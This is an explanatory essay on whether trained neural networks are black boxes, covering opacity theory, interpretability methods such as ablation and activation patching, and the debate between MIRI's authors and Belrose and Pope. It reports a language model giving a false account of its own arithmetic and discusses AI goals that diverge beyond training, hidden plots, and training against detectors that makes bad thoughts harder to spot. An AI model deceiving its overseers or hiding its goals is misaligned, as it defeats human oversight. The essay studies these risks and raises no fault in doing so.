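# Are advanced AI systems black boxes, or can they be understood while they are trained?

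## What is visible and what is unknown in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers write a training program that sets these numbers, rather than choosing them by hand. The program starts from random values and adjusts them gradually until the function performs well on a large collection of examples. Today's widely used chatbots and image generators are neural networks, and so is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A modern language model has billions of parameters, often hundreds of billions.

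SE Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people can read the mathematics, training method and objective they wrote for a network, but mostly don't know the solution that training found. Many therefore call a trained network a "black box", meaning that they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Others object that nothing in a network is hidden, since a computer can print every number in it. Both descriptions are accurate in some sense, and following the arithmetic through once is the easiest way to see how.

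### How a network computes and how it learns

The neurons of a network stand in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further parameter, the bias. It then puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. What comes out is the neuron's activation:

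activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each layer's activations become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each piece of text that might come next. The network uses the same parameters for every input but computes new activations each time. Grosse explains in *Multilayer Perceptrons* that the middle layers are called "hidden" because nobody knows ahead of time what their neurons should compute.

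A single neuron can show how training works. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.87. The sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this into about 0.70. Suppose 0.70 is the probability that a film review is favourable, and the review was favourable, so the right answer is 1. The usual loss, or measure of error, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. Here the loss is about 0.35.

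Gradient descent lowers the loss. The training program first calculates a slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises if the parameter rises a little. For this neuron, the slope for each weight is the output minus the right answer, multiplied by the input that the weight applies to. The output is about 0.3 too low, so the slopes for the three weights are roughly −0.15, −0.18 and −0.03, and the slope for the bias is −0.30. The program then multiplies each slope by a step size, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than usual but makes the effect easy to see, the weights become 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and the bias becomes 0.80. The output on the same review rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.23.

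In a network with many layers, the slope for an early weight depends on everything that comes after it. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the loss and works back towards the input, multiplying slopes using the chain rule of calculus. The program does this for a small batch of examples, changes every parameter, and takes the next batch, perhaps millions of times. Each change has a narrow reason. For example, a weight might rise by 0.15 because a higher value reduced the error on that batch, but the procedure doesn't show what the weight does in the finished network.

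During training, engineers periodically save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. They do this partly so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash, but a checkpoint is also a working network. Anyone who has the file can run it on any input and compare it with earlier and later checkpoints to see how the network changed. Finding out which examples changed which parameters between checkpoints also requires a record of the batches and their order.

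A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, which may be networks, computer programs or the shapes of physical parts. It scores each one, discards the worst, makes randomly altered copies of the best, and repeats. Unlike gradient descent, it does not calculate which way to change each parameter. Engineers can save every generation, as they can save checkpoints. But a surviving design may have ten alterations of which only two helped, and engineers cannot tell from its score which two they were.

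### A network that one can read

"Exclusive or" is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its value is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron can compute it. A neuron that answers yes or no divides the plane of possible inputs by a straight line, and no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. Two hidden neurons and an output neuron can do it. Jurafsky and Martin print a solution from the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, with nine parameters in all:

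h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second has a bias of −1, which keeps it at zero unless both inputs are on, so it computes "and". The output neuron takes the count and subtracts 2 if both inputs are on, which cancels the count of two. The network therefore computes "at least one, and not both". Grosse builds a version from neurons that only switch on or off, and it matches this description exactly. One hidden neuron detects "at least one", the other detects "both", and the output switches on when the first is on and the second is off.

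One can check this reading by ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what changes. With h₂ held at zero, the outputs for the four rows become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The network still responds when an input is on, but it has lost the "not both" condition, as expected if the reading is correct.

These weights are tidy because somebody chose them for a lesson, and training could arrive at others. All four outputs stay the same if one doubles every weight into h₁ and halves the weight out of it, or if one swaps the two hidden neurons. So even here, a reader has to recognise the same mechanism in different sets of numbers. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) gives n! equivalent orderings for a layer with n parameters, which is more than 3.5 million when n is 10.

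### Why the same reading fails at scale

A person who looked at one parameter per second, without sleep, would need about 32 years to look at a billion. Even then, they could interpret a weight only if they knew what its input represented. The weights in the "exclusive or" network made sense because we already knew what x₁ and x₂ meant. In a deep network, only the first layer has inputs like that. Grosse illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The 784 weights into a first-layer neuron form a picture of the same size, and many of these pictures show that the neuron detects edges; one neuron responds to vertical edges in the upper right. The second layer's inputs are the activations of the first, so a person has to understand the first-layer neurons before they can interpret the second layer's weights. A large language model has dozens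 of layers, and its neurons may not each represent a single feature, since the superposition hypothesis holds that a network spreads each feature across many neurons.

SE Gyges points out that when a language model writes a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the earlier words of the poem, a small random factor and the model's billions of parameters. A computer can trace those dependencies, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in. Beisbart and Räz (2022) likewise write in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know all the parameters still do not understand the network, because they cannot easily map the activity of its neurons to features that people recognise in the data.

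Søgaard considers five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. The networks are big. They are continuous, meaning that they compute with graded quantities rather than yes-or-no values. They are nonlinear, so their outputs are not just weighted sums of their inputs. They are "instrumental", meaning that nobody has assigned a meaning to their hidden variables, and "incremental", meaning that they learn from batches of data in an order that affects the result. He then distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say on inspection why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data.

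Søgaard's test is to add one property to a small, transparent model and see whether the model becomes opaque. One such model is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules, that answers 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. The tree computes "exclusive or" on "red" and "box", which is nonlinear, but it is still easy to understand, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. Neither does continuity, since small probabilistic classifiers are continuous and clear. Hidden variables are no more of a problem than writing "mass" for volume times density in physics. But no one could follow a tree with a million nested rules, and Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from incremental learning, unless the order of the data is guaranteed to make no difference. Even a network with only two parameters can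 be training-opaque if it was trained on thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded.

Testing the properties one at a time could miss a property that makes a network opaque only in combination with others. If a network's neurons applied no nonlinear function, its layers would multiply out into a single layer, as both Grosse and Jurafsky and Martin show. A digit recogniser with 784 pixels, ten outputs and a billion parameters would reduce, without loss, to 7,840 weights (and ten biases), each linking one pixel to one digit. Nonlinearity prevents this reduction, so it is part of the explanation for why size is such an obstacle. Søgaard considers the objection that the properties act together, and replies that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque. That is good evidence that opacity requires size, but it doesn't explain how size causes opacity, and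 he says he has no proof that size is the only source.

Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, also doubts that quantity alone explains the opacity of machine learning. He collects statements about this opacity from working scientists and commentators, and asks how far an idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys accounts for the difficulties they describe. Humphreys calls a computation "epistemically opaque" when it has too many relevant steps for a person to follow. Beisbart accepts that this is true of some machine learning and causes part of the difficulty. Another part is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of these models. A litre of air contains vastly more molecules than any network has parameters, and nobody can follow them, but temperature and pressure describe the air well enough for most purposes. Networks could become intelligible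 without becoming smaller if comparable descriptions of them exist. Otherwise, every accurate explanation of a large network will be about as long as the network, a possibility that SE Gyges takes seriously for highly optimised systems.

### Four things that "black box" can mean

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers called models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant. Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability); every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning (decomposability); or the training algorithm is well understood, for instance because there is a proof that it settles on a single solution (algorithmic transparency). A model can have one of these and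 lack another. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, come with proofs about training that deep networks do not have. But to match the accuracy of a deep network, they often need inputs so heavily processed that the individual weights no longer mean much to a reader. Lipton asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to define the term first.

"Black box" also has several meanings. People use it when they have no access to a system's internals, when they have access but still do not understand them, when nobody can explain a particular output, and when nobody can predict what the system will do with new inputs.

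A customer using a company's chatbot sees only the text that goes in and comes out. The company's engineers can read every parameter and activation of the same model, and so can everyone else if the company publishes the parameters. Søgaard contrasts a network with a doctor who may have unknowingly come to associate bushy eyebrows with sleep apnoea because all her earlier patients with that diagnosis had them. A new patient with bushy eyebrows cannot inspect her reasoning, and perhaps she cannot either. A network's computation is explicit from end to end, but it is, in his words, "too complex". The training history can also be inspected if somebody kept it, but it is too large to digest. For a network with n parameters and m batches, Søgaard estimates that a summary would have to cover at least m × n² interactions, and m and n usually have six to eight digits.

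So a developer can have full access to a model and almost no understanding of it, which is the usual situation with large language models. Other kinds of models can have the same problem. In an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagined a linear model that diagnoses diabetes from a million features. Its training is well understood and every weight belongs to a named feature, but if the evidence is spread across all the features, describing only the few largest weights may misrepresent what the model does. Single weights can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

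Explaining one output is a smaller task than understanding a model, and there are many tools for it. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that would most change an image classifier's answer if altered. The map holds only for that image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can yield a very different one. Explanations in words carry a greater risk, because a system can learn to produce sentences that people find plausible but that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. SE Gyges describes a language model that, when asked how it had added two numbers, said it had carried the digits in the schoolbook way. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had used a different method. Søgaard also reports a problem with explanations that point to past training examples, because if two networks see the same data in the same order but start from different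 random values, different examples will account for their behaviour.

Prediction is the hardest of the four to define, because a developer can always find out what a network does with a given input by running it. The difficulty is with inputs that nobody has tried. Beisbart writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that computer scientists struggle to understand why a given input leads to a certain output and why some models do exceptionally well on new data. Models can also fail unexpectedly on new data. In research that Lipton cites, image classifiers that scored well on ordinary test pictures misclassified pictures with changes too slight for a person to see.

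People can predict a system's output well without understanding how the system works. In an example that Beisbart and Räz take from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, a programmer who calls a ready-made factorial routine knows what it will return without seeing the code. AlphaFold 2, a looser example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of the predictions that can be checked against data are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction, though nobody can tell what it will be by looking at the network's parameters.

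An explanation in words also doesn't always allow predictions. "At least one, and not both" correctly describes the small network above for every input it was built for. But the description doesn't cover inputs such as 0.5 and 0.5, for which the network outputs 1, or 2 and 0, for which it outputs 0. The consequences of using a rule can also be hard to see even when the rule is simple. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Their risk was lower in the hospital records because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Anyone who knew the rule could predict the model's output for the next patient with asthma. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

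## The case that learned systems are too opaque to predict

Anyone who knew the pneumonia model's rule about asthma could see that it was dangerous. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a model with a harmful rule that nobody can find. Bostrom is a philosopher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky has since become the best-known defender of the view that learned systems are too opaque to predict.

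### The bank's loan program

A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never receives an applicant's race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling. In a test of ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

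Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if a complicated neural network, or the product of a genetic algorithm, is judging applicants by race, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does so. A decision tree would be much easier to inspect, and so would a Bayesian network, which is a chart of named variables and the probabilities that link them. An auditor who read one of these might discover that it uses address as a proxy for race, by penalising applicants who were born in, or used to live in, very poor areas.

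The ten test applications exposed the discrimination without anyone looking inside the algorithm. An auditor could also resubmit one application with only the old address changed, a test that would work on a neural network too. But the auditor would have to think of the address first, while someone reading an understandable model could find it without knowing what to look for.

Søgaard's tree with a million rules suggests that the contrast with decision trees also depends on size. Any network built from ReLU neurons can be converted into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, because once we know which neurons output zero for a given input, the rest of the calculation is just weighted sums. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the tree might need a branch for each. The bank's auditor therefore needs a small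 model, not just one that is a tree.

### What Deep Blue's programmers could predict

Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat predictability as a separate requirement from transparency. They compare it to the legal principle that judges follow precedent, which lets people sign a contract knowing how a court will enforce it. A system can be transparent and still be unpredictable in its details. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, though they could predict that those moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Deep Blue calculated the consequences of a move more accurately than they could.

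Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a general AI to be like Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't predict its specific moves. Engineers can't list good behaviours for situations that nobody has imagined, so they would have to verify what the system is trying to do. Inspecting its design might show that it was searching for ethical solutions, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the part that scored positions. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted, with some confidence, what would happen if they changed it. No engineer writes the equivalent part of a neural network, so its developers can't predict its individual moves or,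 on this view, the aim behind them.

### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, its weights fill a table with a million entries, and a large language model has many tables bigger than that. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows what is going on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". (A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions.)

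Yudkowsky uses "black box" to mean a system that people can inspect but don't understand. Researchers can graph which earlier words each layer of a language model draws on most, but he objects that these attention graphs don't help determine whether the system was planning to kill people. He also thinks that the model's matrices of numbers probably encode alien concepts, ones that people do not use. Even someone who could find these concepts in the numbers might then be unable to translate them. This is a stronger claim than saying that the numbers are hard to interpret, and researchers can test it by checking whether the features inside networks have meanings that people recognise.

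### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares call the second chapter of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Grown, Not Crafted". Soares, MIRI's president, explained the phrase in Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually trace the problem to something they wrote. Before the year 2000, many programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900, so programmers found that code and changed it. When a chatbot threatened a reporter, engineers had no such line to change, because the AI is made up of numbers tuned by a process they wrote, and they didn't write the numbers themselves.

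According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about photosynthesis. They also compare a model's weights to DNA. Biologists have linked some genes to particular traits, but they would struggle to predict from an individual's DNA how that individual will behave in a wide range of conditions. Engineers know even less about how weights relate to behaviour.

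People who disagree with the book's conclusion use the same comparison. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025): a gardener can water and weed, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

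The comparison is weaker as an argument about prediction. A gardener who can't explain how a tomato plant works still knows that the seed will produce tomatoes, because people have grown many of them. Soares answers that each new AI model is unlike the last. He told Mounk that nobody can predict how capable a new model will be until its developers run it.

### The argument and its premises

The position rests on four premises:

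1. Training selects parameters for performance and not for legibility.
2. Many different internal mechanisms would perform equally well on the training data.
3. Mechanisms that agree on the training data can behave differently on new inputs.
4. Nobody can yet tell from the parameters which mechanism a network has learned.

If these claims are all true, developers cannot predict from good behaviour in training how a system will behave in situations unlike the ones they have tried.

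The "exclusive or" network shows how two mechanisms can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. Suppose the training data leave out the row in which both inputs are 1. A network that computes "exclusive or" and one that computes plain "or" will both get the other three rows right. On the missing row, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

Many different rules can fit the same records perfectly. If a bank records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 1,024 possible kinds of applicant. Suppose its records cover 1,000 of them. Each of the other 24 could be approved or refused, so 2²⁴ rules, or almost 17 million, fit the records. Most of these are arbitrary patterns that gradient descent is unlikely to find, so the count alone is little guide to what a network will learn. But the argument holds if even two plausible rules fit the records and disagree about the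 remaining applicants, such as one based on income and one based on address.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a system's goals are more likely than its beliefs to go wrong in this way. A false belief about the world leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so gradient descent corrects it. But a goal that matches the developers' wishes on every training example does not raise the loss, even if it differs from those wishes elsewhere. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and those who liked sugar were more likely to find energy-rich food. People ended up wanting the sweetness itself, and once they could make their own sweeteners they invented sucralose, which has no nutritional value. Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and much of the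 dispute is about whether gradient descent is similar enough to evolution for the comparison to hold.

The second and third premises follow from the fact that a finite set of examples doesn't determine a rule, so better tools would not change them. Only experiments can show how often trained networks actually diverge, and how badly.

The other two premises describe current practice, which developers could change, for instance by rewarding networks for being easy to interpret. Yudkowsky objects that training a network against a detector of bad thoughts will produce fewer of them but also make them harder to detect. This is a serious problem for that method, but it doesn't rule out designs that are easier to interpret from the start.

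### How much can anyone read today?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in a briefing that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and later told the UK Parliament the same. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in their supplement that researchers in the field objected at once. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. A partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate later conceded it was untrue.

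Yudkowsky and Soares support interpretability research. They say they once told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way to, and that they would still recommend this. One of the most impressive results they had seen by the end of 2024 came from Transluce, an independent lab. It dealt with a mistake many language models were making at the time, which was to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

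Transluce's researchers recorded which text most strongly activated each neuron in a fairly small model, then had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the summaries linked some of the most active neurons to the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

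Yudkowsky applauded because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. But he pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing some associations for millions of positions isn't the same as knowing everything one of them means. The researchers were also explaining an error people already knew about. To predict it, they would have had to find the link between decimals and dates before anyone asked the question.

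Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without a calculation, that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what the big problems in AI require. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) describes two signs of understanding that are easier to check. Researchers who understood a network could hand-write small programs that do part of what it does, where nobody had known how to write such programs before. They could also identify its strange failures in advance instead of by trial and error.

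Some people outside MIRI are more pessimistic about interpretability research. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves because the field rests on a flawed assumption.

### The argument from ordering

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think networks must stay unreadable forever. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says people could overcome the difficulties he describes if they had a century of work and unlimited retries. Soares worries that understanding will come after the capability it was needed for. He argued this in *AI as a science*, and again a few weeks later in reply to an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope.

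Soares expects that if researchers could see in detail how a language model calculates its outputs, they would find a mess of hacks and coincidences, like the old workarounds in a large company's code. The mess wastes computation and causes errors, so researchers who untangle it will learn how to build a more capable model. Soares guesses that they will notice the inefficiencies before they notice that the model has the wrong goals. Other developers can use the improvements immediately. Research that might eventually let people control AI would first make it more powerful, and somebody could build a dangerous system in the meantime.

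This is a prediction, and Soares doesn't give an example of interpretability research that improved capabilities in this way. If he is right, spending a billion dollars on the field could also help developers build more powerful systems, unless they stop building them while the research goes on. Soares wants them to stop, and he thinks a pause to allow more alignment research would not be enough.

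Soares argues that developers can't safely test an AI in a situation where it really could overpower them. He compares this to testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock-dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still punish him, so observers would learn little from the test about what he would do with an army. Developers would therefore have to rely on a theory that links an AI's behaviour in the laboratory to its behaviour when it could overpower them. He adds that even a good theory of how AI systems think may fail the first time it matters. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would be badly wrong for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

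A commenter on Soares's essay objects that control usually develops together with capability. The commenter disputes the claim that the Wright brothers succeeded because they worked out how to steer before they added an engine. In the commenter's account, the brothers spent years improving their gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and collected their own data. They solved the control problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. On this view, researchers need to have capable AI systems before they can learn how to control them.

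The Wright brothers could crash a glider and try again, but Soares's argument is about a system whose first serious failure would leave developers no second attempt. The disagreement is therefore about how much developers can learn about the most powerful systems from the failures of weaker ones.

### Would any capable system be as opaque?

A common reply to the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" is that a network is hard to read because of the world it has learned about, and that engineers could not have made it clearer by avoiding matrices. Any system that predicted human writing equally well would also have to represent the things people write about, from tax law to chess openings, and would be just as hard to read. Matrices may even be one of the easier options to study, because a computer can print every weight and repeat every calculation exactly. By comparison, a brain's neurons fire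 at irregular times, and nobody can read out the strengths of all its connections.

Cole Wyeth discusses the hope for a clearer alternative in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he describes as intuitive speculation. A commenter asks whether a more legible AI would have facts such as "tyres are usually black" written into its source code. Including all such facts would make the code enormous and inscrutable, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that discovers them for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model that Yudkowsky considers inscrutable.

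Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He cites a proof by the computer scientist Shane Legg that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Wyeth also notes that a file compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, since any visible pattern would allow more compression. He therefore expects that even an elegant learning algorithm would eventually turn itself into something that looks like noise.

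Legg's result sets a minimum length for a good predictor, but a long description can still be readable. An encyclopaedia is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but it is decomposable in Lipton's terms, because a reader can look up one entry, understand it and correct it. The reply shows that a capable system must be complicated. To show that it must be as opaque as today's networks, one would also have to show that its parts can't have separate meanings. The machine learning researcher Bryon Aragam thinks they can, and says in SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* that even the biggest networks can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning".

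Chess is a counterexample to part of the reply. For decades, programmers hand-wrote evaluation functions, which score a position by factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. An automatic search through possible decision trees would probably never have found a good evaluation function, but people wrote good ones because they understood chess. So a blind search's failure to find a legible program isn't evidence that none exists. People who make this point accept that the hand-built approach is slower, but argue that it might have kept improving if neural networks had not replaced it.

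But neural networks replaced the hand-built chess evaluator because they evaluate positions better, and the reply was about systems of equal ability. Chess also has a few fixed rules and one clear goal, unlike human language. The example shows that people can build understandable systems that are extremely good at a narrow task. Nobody has built one by hand that can converse like a modern language model, despite decades of attempts to write down knowledge as explicit rules.

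People who accept this history still disagree about whether inscrutability was inevitable. Some think it was, because any system that weighs many uncertain clues together will look something like a large table of weights. Others compare AI to secure software, which engineers write under restrictions that let them prove things about the result. They think AI systems are hard to read because the field chose a method that ignores legibility. Even if opacity was inevitable, that offers little comfort about safety. If every sufficiently capable system would be this opaque, developers have no clearer design to switch to, which strengthens the case for not building such systems.

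A less ambitious hope is to make only a system's goals legible. The system might store its knowledge in a form nobody can read, but have a separate, readable part that determines what it tries to achieve. Its developers would then know its goal, as Deep Blue's programmers knew that the program was trying to win. Current language models have no such part, since the same weights contain everything they have learned. Wyeth doubts that short, clear code would provide one. He points out that developers already know exactly what loss they train a language model to reduce, but the trained model may be pursuing something else.

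## The case that learned systems remain open to inspection

Yudkowsky accepts that people can inspect a neural network but denies that they understand it. His opponents think he undervalues inspection. They argue that no system this complicated has ever been so easy to study, because a developer can see everything that happens inside a network and experiment on any part of it.

### What full access allows

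A developer who has a model's parameters can read and change any of them. They can also read or overwrite any activation while the model runs. If they fix the random choices and the order in which the hardware adds numbers, they can repeat a computation exactly, or repeat it with one change. They can save the model at any point in training and keep all the data.

They don't have to save every stage to be able to study it. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each taking up two bytes, and trains for a million steps. One copy is 200 gigabytes, so a copy after every step would come to 200 petabytes. A copy after every thousandth step comes to 200 terabytes, which a large developer can afford to store. To see what happened in between, the developer goes back to the nearest checkpoint and repeats the missing steps with the same data in the same order. (They also need the training program's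 own running totals, which can make each copy several times larger.)

Biologists can't do anything like this with a brain. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), by the amateur researcher James Henry, compares language models with brains. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the wiring does and why. Henry doesn't think incomplete understanding makes either the worm or a language model a black box, since researchers can still look inside.

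The worm could also serve as a warning, since forty years with a complete wiring diagram have not been enough to understand it, but neural networks are easier to experiment on. Researchers can routinely copy a network, change one connection and run both copies on the same input. Biologists can't do this with the worm, and its diagram shows only which neurons connect.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

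The simplest such experiment is ablation, which removed the "not both" condition from the "exclusive or" network. In a language model, researchers might set the activations of one group of neurons to zero and check whether the model can still complete "The capital of France is". If it no longer answers "Paris", it depended on those neurons. But their role may have been general, such as recognising that the sentence calls for a place. Those activations may also never be zero in normal use, so the failure may only show that the network works poorly with unusual values. Researchers therefore often replace the activations with their averages rather than with zeros.

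Activation patching is more specific, because it replaces the activations with those from a different input:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and check that its answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", check that its answer is "Berlin", and store all the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again. At one layer, replace the activations at the word "France" with the stored ones for "Germany".
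4. Let the model compute the remaining layers as usual and read the answer.

If the answer is now "Berlin", the replaced activations carried the information about which country the sentence was about. If it is still "Paris", the information was somewhere else, or the model had a second copy of it. Researchers repeat the test for every layer and every word to map where the information goes. They usually find that a patch at the country's name changes the answer in early layers but not in later ones. By then the model has already copied the relevant information to the end of the sentence, so only a patch at the last word changes the answer.

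The change is often partial, so researchers measure it. A language model scores each possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "Berlin" scores 6 points lower than "Paris" on the French sentence and 6 points higher on the German one. If "Berlin" scores 3 points higher than "Paris" after the patch, the patch has moved the difference by 9 of the 12 points, or 75%.

Researchers would learn nothing from replacing everything at the first layer, because that would be the same as typing "Germany". The experiment becomes informative when making the replacement in a small part of the network is enough to change the answer.

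One can do the same thing by hand in the "exclusive or" network. With inputs 1 and 0, the hidden neurons output 1 and 0, and the answer is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, they output 2 and 1, and the answer is 0. Copying only the second neuron's activation from the second run into the first makes the output neuron compute 1 − 2, which ReLU turns into 0. The answer switches, as it should if that neuron detects that both inputs are 1. Copying only the first neuron's activation gives 2, an answer that neither run produced. Patches in large models can also create combinations of activations that the network would never produce on its own, and these are harder to interpret.

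These experiments are better evidence than a plausible story about what a neuron does, because they test what happens when the neuron is changed. But when researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so an important part can look unimportant. The map for "France" also shows where the model stores the country, but not how it gets from "Germany" to "Berlin". *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper in the philosophy of science, compares this research to how biologists divide an organism into functions and locate each one. It warns that the work may take far more time and labour than using tools that explain single outputs.

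### Are neural networks "white boxes"?

The best-known defence of this position, which doesn't depend on such maps, comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Belrose was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research, she called neural networks "white boxes" because developers have full read and write access to their internals. She and Pope made the same argument later that year in *AI is easy to control*.

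Belrose contrasts training a network with raising a child. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and scanners pick up only coarse signs of their activity, such as blood flow. Electrodes can measure single neurons but reach only a tiny fraction of them. Parents therefore have to shape a child from outside, by example, reward and punishment. The child may do the opposite of what they intended, though most people turn out reasonably well. Developers can shape a network much more directly, because backpropagation calculates how to change every weight to improve performance on whatever measure they choose.

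She concludes that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick". She writes that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would almost surely make it less likely to do so in future. Gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and a secret plot doesn't help a model get better ratings. In the joint essay, she and Pope add that training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance.

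Gradient descent can only act on what affects the loss, however. Suppose somebody adds a third hidden neuron to the "exclusive or" network:

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

This neuron outputs 0 for all four rows of the table. A small change to any of its incoming or outgoing weights doesn't affect the answers, so all its slopes are 0 and gradient descent never changes it. But with inputs of 2 and 2, it switches on and can alter the output.

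This example partly supports Belrose, since nothing would have driven gradient descent to build the neuron. In a large network, though, each parameter contributes to many things, so training on one task might create a mechanism that is inactive on the training data, or might weaken one by accident. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often.

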